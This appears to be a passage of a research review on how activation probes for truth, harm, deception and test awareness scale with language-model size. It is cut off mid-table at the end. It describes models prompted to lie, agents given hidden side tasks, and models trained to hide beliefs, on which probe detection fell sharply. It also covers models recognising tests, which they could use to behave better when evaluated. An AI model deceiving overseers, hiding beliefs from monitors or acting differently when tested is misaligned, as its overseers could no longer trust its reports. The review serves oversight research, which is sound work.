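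The control is weak in two ways. First, a model that guessed at random would pass one pair in four, so some of the facts that passed may be lucky guesses. Second, models can know the same fact more or less firmly. The 0.5B model may judge many of these statements correctly by a margin so narrow that a change of wording would reverse the judgment. The dataset words each claim in ten ways, including one from a user who doubts the answer and one from a user who claims to have taught the subject for years. Larger models may know the same facts more firmly, which is still a difference in knowledge.

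The differences between families also count against the purely factual account. Li compared 100 open models with known release dates and found that newer models recall no more facts than older ones of the same size. If truth probes measured only stored facts, a Qwen3.5 model and an older Qwen2.5 model of equal size should have similar errors, but at 8B the fitted laws give 0.057 and 0.094, respectively. Something besides storage has improved, possibly the ability to infer an answer. For example, one test pair contrasts Hindi and Korean as the original language of *Kahin Aar Kahin Paar*, and a model with no knowledge of the film could guess from the title. Li designed his questions to exclude facts that can be guessed this way.

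Which explanation is right matters a lot for weak supervision. A supervisor wants a model to report what it knows, and a probe that improves because the model knows more does not make those reports easier to elicit. The sycophancy results come closer to supporting the argument, because they show improvement on facts that even the smallest model mostly gets right.

### Predicting larger models

Wu and Wei tested their laws by fitting them to the smallest models in a family, at least three each time, and predicting the error of the next size up, with a million labels where available. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of 72 cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models in the fit was within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

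A margin of 0.02 is generous when the error is around 0.06, so Wu and Wei also counted predictions that missed by no more than a quarter of the measured error. The law again met the criterion 72% of the time, compared with 49% for the assumption that the next model would be exactly as good as the last. That assumption is a strong baseline because neighbouring sizes differ so little. Predictions across all label counts, including small ones, were less accurate, with 47% within 0.02.

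The longer test is more informative. Wu and Wei fitted the law on the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models and predicted the four larger ones, on 11 combinations of probe and task:

| Predicted model | Law within 0.02 | Assuming no change from 3B, within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 64% | 64% |
| 14B | 73% | 27% |
| 32B | 64% | 27% |
| 72B | 73% | 18% |

The law's accuracy does not decline over a 24-fold increase in model size. On the two largest models, 32B and 72B, its median error is 0.010, and it outperforms the assumption of no change by 45 percentage points. That lead is based on only 11 combinations, so its interval is wide, from 9 to 77 points.

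Wu and Wei tested whether the law correctly predicts which models can reach an error of 0.15 or 0.10 within a million labels. It agreed with the measurements in 80 of 84 cases. They also fitted formulas with a minimum error that neither larger models nor more labels can remove. The fitted minimum was zero on five tasks and 0.002 on policy violation, so up to 72B there is no sign that improvement is about to stop. A nonzero minimum remains possible, since the interval extends to 0.023 for policy violation and 0.033 for prompt injection.

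Measured error must eventually level off above zero, because datasets contain mistakes. If 2% of the entries in Wikidata5M were out of date or mistaken, 2% of the statements labelled true would be false. Even a perfect probe could rank those no better than chance against the statements labelled false, so its measured error would be 0.01.

### Post-trained, mixture-of-experts and partly trained models

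Wu and Wei fitted the laws on base models, but users talk to post-trained ones. With the single-layer probe on truth, post-trained Qwen2.5 had a lower error than the base model at all seven sizes. With 100,000 labels, its error was between 0.60 and 0.87 times that of the base model, and its slope was slightly steeper (α of 0.30 against 0.27). Post-training had a larger effect on the number of labels needed. The constant B dropped from 281 to 16, so a post-trained model gets halfway with a small fraction of the labels its base model needs. The base-model laws overestimated the post-trained error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average.

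OLMo-3 shows the same pattern. At 7B, post-training lowers the truth probe's error from 0.111 to 0.096 with a million labels, and from 0.21 to about 0.15 with a thousand. With a million labels, nearly all of the improvement comes from supervised finetuning, the first stage of post-training. Part of the improvement may come from the format, since every example is presented as a user's message, and base models have had less training on such messages. The improvement was measured on plain statements of fact, not on the sycophantic lies that Ying and colleagues found harder to detect after post-training.

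Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The Qwen3.5 mixture model has about 35B parameters, of which 3B are active per token, and its truth error with the single-layer probe is 0.044. The law for ordinary Qwen3.5 models gives 0.028 at 35B and 0.089 at 3B, so the mixture's error matches that of an ordinary model of roughly 13B. The error of a Gemma-4 model with 26B parameters and 4B active matches that of an ordinary model of about 15B. Li similarly found that total parameters predict a mixture model's factual knowledge better than active parameters do. This is consistent with the truth trend depending largely on stored knowledge.

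Training also lowers the error at a fixed model size. Wu and Wei probed OLMo-3 7B at several points during pretraining. Its truth error was 0.286 after 10,000 steps, 0.151 at the end of the first stage (about 1.4 million steps), and 0.111 in the finished base model. Based on OLMo-3's own slope for the single-layer probe, tripling the number of parameters would lower the error by as much as the training after the first stage did. Comparing a partly trained small model with a fully trained large one would therefore exaggerate the effect of size.

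### Extrapolating to much larger models

If doubling model size multiplies the error by f, halving the error takes log 0.5 / log f doublings. For Qwen3.5, where f is 0.76, that is 2.5 doublings, or a model about 6 times larger. For Qwen2.5, where f is 0.86, it takes 4.6 doublings, or a model 24 times larger. For Ministral-3, where f is 0.93, it takes 9.6 doublings, or a model about 750 times larger.

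Extending each family's truth law to a model with 1,000B parameters gives this range:

| Family | Largest model measured | Increase in size to 1,000B | Truth error at 1,000B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 110 times | 0.008 |
| Gemma-4 | 31B | 32 times | 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 14 times | 0.033 |
| OLMo-3 | 32B | 31 times | 0.046 |
| Ministral-3 | 14B | 71 times | 0.052 |

The highest estimate is more than six times the lowest. The Qwen2.5 extrapolation is the only one shorter than the 24-fold range over which Wu and Wei tested the law, and the only one whose slope is based on a wide range of model sizes. It gives an error of 0.033, about 40% lower than the 72B model's. The label formula gives a halfway point of about 110 labels. At 1,000B, the Qwen2.5 law gives an error of 0.003 for general harm and 0.042 for policy violation, the latter only a third lower than at 72B.

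This evidence suggests that truth and harm probes would work better on a trillion-parameter model than on today's 72B models, but would still be imperfect on the harder tasks. An error of 0.04 would matter for a monitor that checks millions of messages a day.

### Size and capability

The second premise concerns far more capable models, and parameter count is a doubtful proxy for capability. In Wu and Wei's data, the Qwen3.5 law gives a truth error of 0.055 at 9B parameters, and the measured error of Qwen2.5 at 72B is 0.056. In a little over a year, a newer recipe reached about the same error with an eighth of the parameters. Plotting error against parameter count for both families together would therefore give scattered points rather than a line.

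Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that much of the recent growth in AI capability had come from better algorithms, not only more computation, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

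Some of the improvement comes from better training text. In Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), a small-scale experiment combined public model designs and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore have learned very different amounts about the world.

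Li's distinction between facts and skills helps to show what size predicts. Skills such as reasoning and following instructions fit into fewer parameters every year, so a small model from 2026 can match a much larger one from 2023 on standard benchmarks. Arbitrary facts don't compress like this. If the truth trend mostly reflects stored facts, size is the right axis, and a model that improves through better reasoning would gain little truth separability. If the trend reflects how well a model organises what it knows, capability is the better axis, and laws fitted within one generation will underestimate how much newer models improve.

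Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders cannot place those models precisely on Wu and Wei's curves. Li's method estimates an undisclosed parameter count to within a factor of about three. For Qwen2.5's truth law, a threefold mistake in size changes the predicted error by only about a fifth, much less than the difference between model families.

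Pretraining loss might make a better axis. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, and it reflects size, data, training length and design together. Wu and Wei's checkpoints give some support for this, since longer training lowers both loss and probe error at a fixed size, but they suggest a law in size and training length and did not fit one in loss. The choice of axis would change the forecast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A forecast based on loss would therefore have predicted a faster fall in probe error, whatever happened to parameter counts.

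Loss is also an incomplete measure because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, that have about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of the difference. None of Wu and Wei's curves has an axis for reinforcement learning. Their post-trained models had lower truth error than their base models, but these experiments do not show what happens to truth and harm when most of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning.

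## Deception and test awareness, where studies of scale disagree

Researchers have also compared model sizes on deception and test awareness, two properties related to honesty. Deception is when a model asserts something it has reason to know is false. Test awareness is an internal sign that a prompt comes from a test rather than ordinary use, which a model could use to behave better when tested. Probes for deception mostly improve with model size, but the text they are applied to often changes with size too. For test awareness, studies with almost the same method report opposite trends.

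### Models that write their own data

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions on subjects such as business ethics and nutrition and cut each to two options. They asked a model to write a short persuasive argument for one option and told it that persuasiveness could come before accuracy. They counted arguments for the wrong option as deceptive, then fitted logistic regression to the activations at the last token. They tested Qwen2.5 at 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B, plus 1.5B and 7B versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length.

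At 1.5B the probes were at chance. At 7B and 14B they reached 70–80%, and on the 7B reasoning version they passed 90%.

However, each model wrote its own data, and larger models were better at following the instruction to deceive. In an evaluation of the responses, 66.5% of those from the 1.5B model were classed as deceptive, against 79.2% from the 14B model. If these shares apply to the arguments for wrong options, which make up half the data, and the failures look like honest arguments, then even a perfect detector is marked wrong on every failure. Its accuracy is (1 + s)/2, where s is the share of supposedly deceptive arguments that really are deceptive, which gives 83% at 1.5B and 90% at 14B. This difference of about six points is much smaller than the measured rise, so failed instructions alone cannot explain the trend. Boxo and colleagues also filtered out arguments that did not defend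 the assigned option, but this leaves each model with a different set of questions.

Missing knowledge is probably a larger problem. Boxo and colleagues screened the questions for how much factual recall they required and how persuasive each option could be, but not for whether the model knew the answer. If a small model can't tell which option is right, there is no deception for the probe to detect. The reasoning versions may have another advantage if they write out that the assigned option is wrong before they defend it, because that would make the deception easy to read from later activations.

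Boxo and colleagues also counted deception directions by repeatedly fitting a probe and removing its direction until accuracy fell to chance, as Ying and colleagues did for truth. They found about 20 directions in Qwen2.5-3B and nearly 100 in Qwen2.5-14B and the 7B reasoning model. Part of the increase follows from the accuracy trend, because a probe that starts near chance reaches it after fewer removals. Having many directions also has a drawback for a supervisor with few labels, because many of them can fit the same labelled arguments but classify other lies differently.

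### Deception probes on larger models

One remedy is to show every model the same text, as Wu and Wei did for truth and harm. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this for the probes' training data in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled about 163,000 conversations, half of which end in a knowing falsehood, such as a false claim about what the assistant did earlier. They used these to train probes for nine models: five Qwen3.5 models from 2B to 397B, three Nemotron-3 models from 30B to 550B, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

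The test used AI agents that had a normal task and, in half the runs, a hidden second one. It inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" after each step and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". Every probe scored far lower on the smallest model of each family than on the larger ones. The smallest Nemotron has 30B parameters but uses only 3B for each token, so total parameter count is a poor measure of scale here.

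The test data still varied with the model, because each agent produced its own runs. The gap between small and large models also depends on how the question is worded. Across three wordings, a probe's AUROC varied by up to 0.33 on the 2B Qwen model and by at most 0.06 on the Qwen models of 9B and larger.

On most of the larger models, linear probes came within 0.05 of more complex ones. The exception was Kimi K3, where an average of linear probes from six layers reached 0.89, small neural networks on the same activations reached 0.94, and probes that read many tokens reached 0.98. For truth, Wu and Wei found that small neural networks added almost nothing over linear probes. Some of the gap on Kimi K3 may come from how Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted the linear probes, which were still improving at the highest learning rate they tried. Even so, a simple probe may not capture everything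 a very large model's activations contain about deception.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute told 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, to lie about trivia. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. This deals with the problem of models not knowing the answers, though the questions kept for larger models are probably harder. All four lie detectors they tested, two of them activation probes, did better on models that scored higher on a general capability index, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

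Within families, the two probes often disagree. One, called Apollo, reads the activations of the lie itself. The other, Did-You-Lie, reads the model's answer when asked whether it lied. The table gives their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed:

| Model | Apollo | Did-You-Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 E2B | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.82 |
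| Gemma-4 26B (4B active) | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.76 |

In Gemma-4, the Apollo probe improves with each increase in model size, while the Did-You-Lie probe does worse on the largest model than on the smallest. In Qwen3, both probes perform best at 14B, so comparing only the 14B and 32B models would suggest that lies get harder to detect with size.

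Thresholds may cause some of this unevenness. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in how the original Apollo probe's released code set the threshold. When they corrected it, the share of lies the probe caught at a nominal 1% false-alarm rate fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Capability seems to predict detection better than size does. The Apollo probe reaches 0.89 on Qwen3.5-4B, which scores 27 on the capability index, but 0.74 on Qwen3-32B, a larger, older model that scores 16. This is some support for the premise that separability will keep improving in more capable models. But Kimi K2.6, which has the highest index at 54, reaches only 0.84 with Apollo and 0.73 with Did-You-Lie.

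The trend also covers only lies told on request. Cooney and colleagues trained 27B Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that they held the belief. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for Apollo and from 0.81 to 0.65 for Did-You-Lie. Nobody has repeated this at several sizes. Ying and colleagues compared two model sizes on sycophantic lies and found almost no improvement with the larger one.

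### Opposite trends in test awareness

The main studies of test awareness use the same method. Researchers start with 203 questions such as "Do you know that this is an LLM capability assessment?", each paired with a "Yes" and a "No" answer. The difference in means between the two kinds of answer gives one direction per layer. Researchers then apply each direction to 400 other prompts, half from tests and half from ordinary requests. A prompt's score is the average projection of its tokens onto the direction, and the model's score is the result at its best layer.

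Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) use this recipe in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* and report that test awareness follows a power law in model size across four families, from 0.27B to 70B parameters. They tested more than two sizes only for Gemma-3. They left out Qwen2.5, arguing that its training data might have included benchmark questions.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, sampled sizes more densely and kept Qwen in:

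| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.873 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.694 | 0.43 |

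Of the 15 possible pairs of the six Qwen models, the larger model scores higher in seven and lower in eight, so a study of only two sizes could have reported either trend. With 400 prompts, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.025, so differences like the one between 14B and 32B could be noise, but the fall in Gemma-2 is far too large to be noise.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen, but the Qwen results in their appendix don't rise with model size either. In Manek's tests for memorisation, the models could not complete the benchmark's questions from memory, and its text was less predictable to them than similar text, so there is no sign of the direct contamination that would justify excluding Qwen. The studies also used different generations of Gemma. A later paper, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context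 with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), gives AUROCs for every layer, and the best values for Gemma-3 rise from 0.61 at 1B to 0.75 at 4B and 0.79 at 12B.

Those layer-by-layer results also show that a best-layer score can depend on a spike at a single layer. In Gemma-3-12B, the AUROC is 0.79 at layer 16 and 0.46 at layer 17. In the 4B model, the best layer has an AUROC of 0.75, while the layers just before and after it are both at 0.44. Taking the maximum across layers selects such spikes, and models with more layers have more chances to produce one.

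Chaudhary and colleagues score test awareness by how far the AUROC is from 0.5, so 0.22 counts as much as 0.78. In Phi-3 Medium, a 14B Microsoft model, the AUROC furthest from 0.5 is 0.22, at three layers. The probe direction at those layers ranks prompts the opposite way from the one at the layer with the highest AUROC, 0.73. A model can therefore score as more test-aware because its probe ranks prompts backwards more consistently.

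### What the probes respond to

Manek suggests that larger models recognise a test more abstractly, and therefore earlier in their layers. The 14B result makes this doubtful. Manek numbers layers from 1 and reads each one at its input, so a depth of 0.021 in this 48-layer model means the input to the first layer, where the model has only looked up a fixed vector for each token. The direction comes from the answer token, A or B, so at this layer it can only be the difference between the vectors for those two letters. It still separates the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.754, probably because the test prompts are multiple-choice questions and the others are not.

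Singh and Chaudhary studied the cues by asking models whether a prompt came from a test and having another model sort the reasons they gave. Surface cues are the prompt's format and artificial-looking details such as placeholder names. Contextual cues are inferences about the purpose of the prompt, or recognition of a known benchmark:

| Model | Surface cues | Contextual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 96% | 1.5% |
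| Gemma-3-4B | 94% | 4.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.5% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60% | 37% |

A model's stated reasons may not match its internal computation, but a second method, which traces the answer back to individual tokens, gives a consistent result for the Phi-3 pair. The top 5% of tokens account for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and 45% in the larger. If this shift is real, a single "test awareness" score measures different things in models of different sizes. A direction that tracks format could get weaker in larger models even as they get better at recognising tests.

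*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from context in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes fitted on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages flagged 94.5% of chat messages as tests after another model rewrote them in benchmark format. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone had almost no effect. When the probe was fitted on both contexts in both formats, false alarms on the reformatted messages fell to 7.2%. Fitting on more varied labelled examples recovered a direction that narrower examples had missed, as it did with affirmative and negated statements of fact.

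### Changing the wording reverses the trend

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the choice of prompts affects the trend. Noël wrote six prompts presenting a task as a test and six presenting it as ordinary use, and wrapped the same task text in each. Each of the 36 pairings gives a direction. For each direction, Noël scored Qwen2.5 at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B and computed the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size.

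The correlations ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Three pairings that differed only in their ordinary-use wording gave +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. The correlations reported by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek both lie within the full range.

When Noël split the test prompts in half and recomputed the trends, each wording gave nearly the same trend on both halves, so noise in the prompts does not explain the spread. The directions also depend more on wording than on task. Two directions from the same wording and different tasks have a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different wordings have an average cosine of 0.37. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3 at six sizes, where the correlations ran from −0.622 to +0.999, and in OLMo-2 at four. Most wordings gave a positive trend in every family, so there may be a weak tendency to rise with size, but testing a single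 wording is an unreliable way to find it.

Noël then divided the variation in scores among its sources. Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of it. Averaged over wordings, the models' scores span 0.023 AUROC, compared with 0.102 in the published results. Choices left unspecified in the published descriptions, such as which layers to include and which tokens to drop before averaging, accounted for 27.5% of the variation when Noël also varied those. A direction designed to carry no information about testing also reproduced a substantial part of each published score. Noël wrote the 36 pairings, so these shares depend partly on how varied the pairings are, and the largest of the four models has 7B parameters.

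These problems affect some scale trends more than others. The test-awareness method depends on transfer, because it takes a direction from questions about testing and applies it to prompts of a different kind. Wu and Wei fit and test each probe on similar text, so the wording is less likely to determine the result. Claims that truth directions transfer better in larger models are closer to the test-awareness case, because they also depend on transfer.

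More test examples would not fix such comparisons. Noël estimates the share of variation in scores that would reflect real differences between models rather than the choice of prompts and test items. With one wording, the share is 0.018, and unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

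## Theory and control experiments on why size matters

Wu and Wei's trends for truth and harm are much steadier than the trends for test awareness, but a steady trend can still have several causes. Larger models have usually trained on more text, they know more, and their activation vectors are longer. Probe error might fall with size because training organises truth into a clearer feature, as Marks and Tegmark suppose when they suggest that larger models represent more abstract concepts. It might fall because larger models recognise more of the facts. Or longer vectors might make it easier for a flat boundary to divide any two groups, whatever the vectors contain. These explanations make different predictions:

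| Explanation | Probes on models with random weights | Probe error during one model's training | Labels needed as vectors get longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer truth feature | At chance | Falls, perhaps some time after the model has learned the facts | Fewer |
| More knowledge | At chance | Falls as the model learns facts | No clear prediction |
| Longer vectors alone | Better in wider models | Stays the same | More |

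### How training could produce a truth direction

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a small model to show why a truth direction might appear. They hypothesize that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat.

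They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked how certain each event was. Among events with a definite label, 2.1% were marked as false. In pairs of events from the same article, both were false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This is weak support because the labels follow what the article reports, so an accurate report that a meeting did not take place would also count as false.

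In the artificial setting, every training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "British". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random.

Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute and now has to predict y′. If it ignores whether y was correct, the best it can do is give the correct y′ a probability of about ρ every time. If it checks y first, it can be certain of y′ after a correct y and spread its probability evenly after a wrong one. With many possible attributes, checking reduces the average prediction loss by

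H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

Tracking truth reduces prediction loss by 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, 0.08 bits at 0.99 and 0.01 bits at 0.999. It therefore helps a model trained only to predict text, but not much if falsehoods are rare.

The simplest version has a single attention layer, which moves information between tokens. Its weights learn to map a subject to its correct attribute while subtracting the subject, and an attribute to its subject while subtracting the attribute. For "Churchill's nationality, British", these contributions cancel. For "Churchill's nationality, French", four terms remain: minus Churchill, plus British, minus French, and plus the subject that French belongs to.

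The model then rescales each vector to a standard length, a step called layer normalisation. Suppose all the learned coefficients equal 1. Each vector then has one component of size 1 for the current token and another for its position, plus any leftover pieces. Attention averages over two tokens, so each leftover piece has size ½. The vector's length before rescaling is √2 for a true pair and √3 for a false one. After rescaling to length 1, the position component is 0.71 for every true pair and 0.58 for every false one, so a threshold between these values separates the classes. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no flat boundary can separate them before the rescaling. The rescaling also amplifies the prediction of y′ after a true pair, which is how the model benefits from the truth signal.

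They then trained all the weights of such a model, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. It memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 batches. True and false pairs abruptly became linearly separable at about 7,500 batches, after about a million examples. At about the same time, the model began to give the memorised answer a lower probability after a false pair. Separation took longer to appear when falsehoods were rarer, but it still appeared at ρ = 0.999. It did not appear at ρ = 1, where the training data contained no falsehoods.

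Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers with two to nine layers on pairs of English statements, and these models followed the same order. Each model was trained on only one kind of fact, such as where people work. The experiment therefore doesn't show why one direction would work across several kinds of fact, a form of generalization that Marks and Tegmark saw improve with model size.

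### Tests in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues tested two predictions in Llama-3-8B, using statements about the languages people speak. The model assigned about 4.5 times less probability to the correct answer in the next statement after two false statements than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to the activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements. Both results fit the co-occurrence hypothesis.

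They also examined Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. Each input joined four factual statements, with the earlier ones either all true or all false. The probe had to tell which kind of context it was:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
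| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Memorisation and separation overlap far more in Pythia than in the small models. Ravfogel and colleagues think this is because new facts keep appearing throughout its training. They found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the truth signal builds up gradually over many layers. Their mechanism is therefore one way a truth direction can arise, and real models may produce one differently.

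The Pythia results count against the vector-length explanation because the vectors have the same length at every training step. Wu and Wei's results on OLMo-3 checkpoints also count against it, at both 7B and 32B. At 32B, the truth error fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.072 in the finished base model. These results can't show whether the improvement comes from a clearer truth feature or from greater knowledge, since both improve during training.

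Ravfogel and colleagues make no prediction about model size, but they varied the hidden dimension and the number of facts in their one-layer model. Separation at the second subject persisted in every combination except those with a hidden dimension of 32. This looks more like a minimum requirement than the steady improvement that Wu and Wei measured.

Their account still suggests two ways size could matter. First, a model can check a statement only against facts it knows, and larger models store more facts, so the size trend for truth would partly be a trend in knowledge. Second, tracking truth reduces the training loss only slightly when falsehoods are rare, so a model may learn to do it only after it has made the larger reductions available elsewhere, and a bigger or longer-trained model is more likely to have reached that point. No one has tested either possibility in this setting.

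### Longer vectors and arbitrary labels

A linear classifier can fit more arbitrary labellings when it has more dimensions to work with. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 how many. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, which means that no flat boundary passes through more than d of them. In a plane, for example, no three points may lie on one line. The number of ways to label the points with two classes that a flat boundary can separate is

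C(N, d) = 2 · [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d) ],

where the terms in the brackets are binomial coefficients, the number of ways to choose 0, 1, and so on up to d items from N − 1. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are those in which opposite corners share a label.

Dividing by the 2^N possible labellings gives the chance that random labels are separable. This equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 4,000 points there are 3,999 tosses, which give about 2,000 heads with a standard deviation of 32. The hidden dimensions of the Qwen2.5 models then determine the result:

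| Qwen2.5 model | Hidden dimension | Chance that 4,000 random labels are separable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | Less than 1 in 10^280 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | Less than 1 in 10^48 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 94% |
| 7B | 3,584 | Over 99.99% |
| 14B and 32B | 5,120 | 100% |
| 72B | 8,192 | 100% |

At 72B, a perfect fit to 4,000 training examples is therefore not evidence that the activations contain the concept. A probe could fit a supervisor's wrong labels as exactly as the right ones unless a weight penalty prevented it. The same is true of the all-layer probe, even with far more examples.

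Teo and colleagues, who argued from an experiment on emotion that abstract concepts need long vectors, give a related result. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the best classifier in a family can match random labels on a sample. For linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most L, and normally distributed activations, they show that it is at most a constant times

L · √(D / N),

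where D is the hidden dimension and N the number of examples. Going from 896 to 8,192 dimensions triples this bound, and it takes about nine times as many examples to bring it back down.

Teo and colleagues infer that linear classifiers perform worse when activations have fewer dimensions. But the bound behind this inference concerns the capacity to fit any labels, including meaningless ones. In learning theory, a larger capacity allows a bigger gap between performance on training data and on new data. If the number of dimensions were the only difference between models, one would therefore expect probes on larger models to need more labels.

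Wu and Wei's single-layer probe needs 1,788 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error at 0.5B, but only 15 at 72B, even though it has nine times as many weights to fit at 72B. A concept that stands out more in the larger model would explain this, but the probe's greater capacity to fit arbitrary boundaries would not.

A larger hidden dimension could still help by giving a model space to store more features without interference. Across Wu and Wei's 20 base models, the hidden dimension predicts probe error about as well as the parameter count over all six tasks, and somewhat better on truth. The number of layers predicts it worse in both cases. In Qwen2.5, the hidden dimension grows roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.44, so a trend with one is almost automatically a trend with the other.

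The 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models partly avoid this problem because both have a hidden dimension of 5,120. If vector length alone mattered, their probes should perform alike. But on all six tasks, the 32B model needs fewer labels to reach an error of 0.10, including 9,900 against 17,000 for truth and 29,000 against 96,000 for jailbreaks. The evidence is mixed, though, because the 32B model needs more labels to reach an error of 0.15 on truth (6,800 against 3,700). These figures also come from the all-layer probe, which reads 64 layers of the 32B model and 48 of the 14B model.

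### What held-out tests miss

A probe trained on random labels would score about 0.5 on new examples in any number of dimensions. Most of the studies above test on held-out data, so Cover's result cannot by itself explain their trends. But longer vectors still affect held-out scores in two other ways.

A rule that is not linear in a small space can become linear in a larger one. Suppose an example has two features, each +1 or −1, and belongs to the positive class when they match. No straight line separates the classes in two dimensions. If the vector also contains the product of the two features, a threshold on that product classifies every example correctly, including new ones. A network computes many non-linear combinations of its inputs, and a wider one computes more of them, even with random weights. Probe accuracy on new data could therefore rise with width even if the model has learned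 nothing about truth.

Random-weight models test for this effect. Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and took activations from layer 12 for statements about classes of animals. They fitted probes on 70% of the statements and tested them on the rest:

| Probe | AUROC with random weights | AUROC with trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
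| Small neural network | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Difference in means | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine (a linear classifier with the widest margin) | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The architecture and vector length are identical in both columns, so training accounts for nearly all of the difference. But the test covers only one model, one layer and one topic. Ruling out an effect of width on the size trend would require random-weight models of several sizes to all score near chance. The test also can't show whether the difference comes from a truth feature or from knowledge, because a model with random weights has neither.

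The other effect comes from words that appear in both the training and the test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured it for probes that identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For their control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. Grammar is useless here, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task *selectivity*:

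| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
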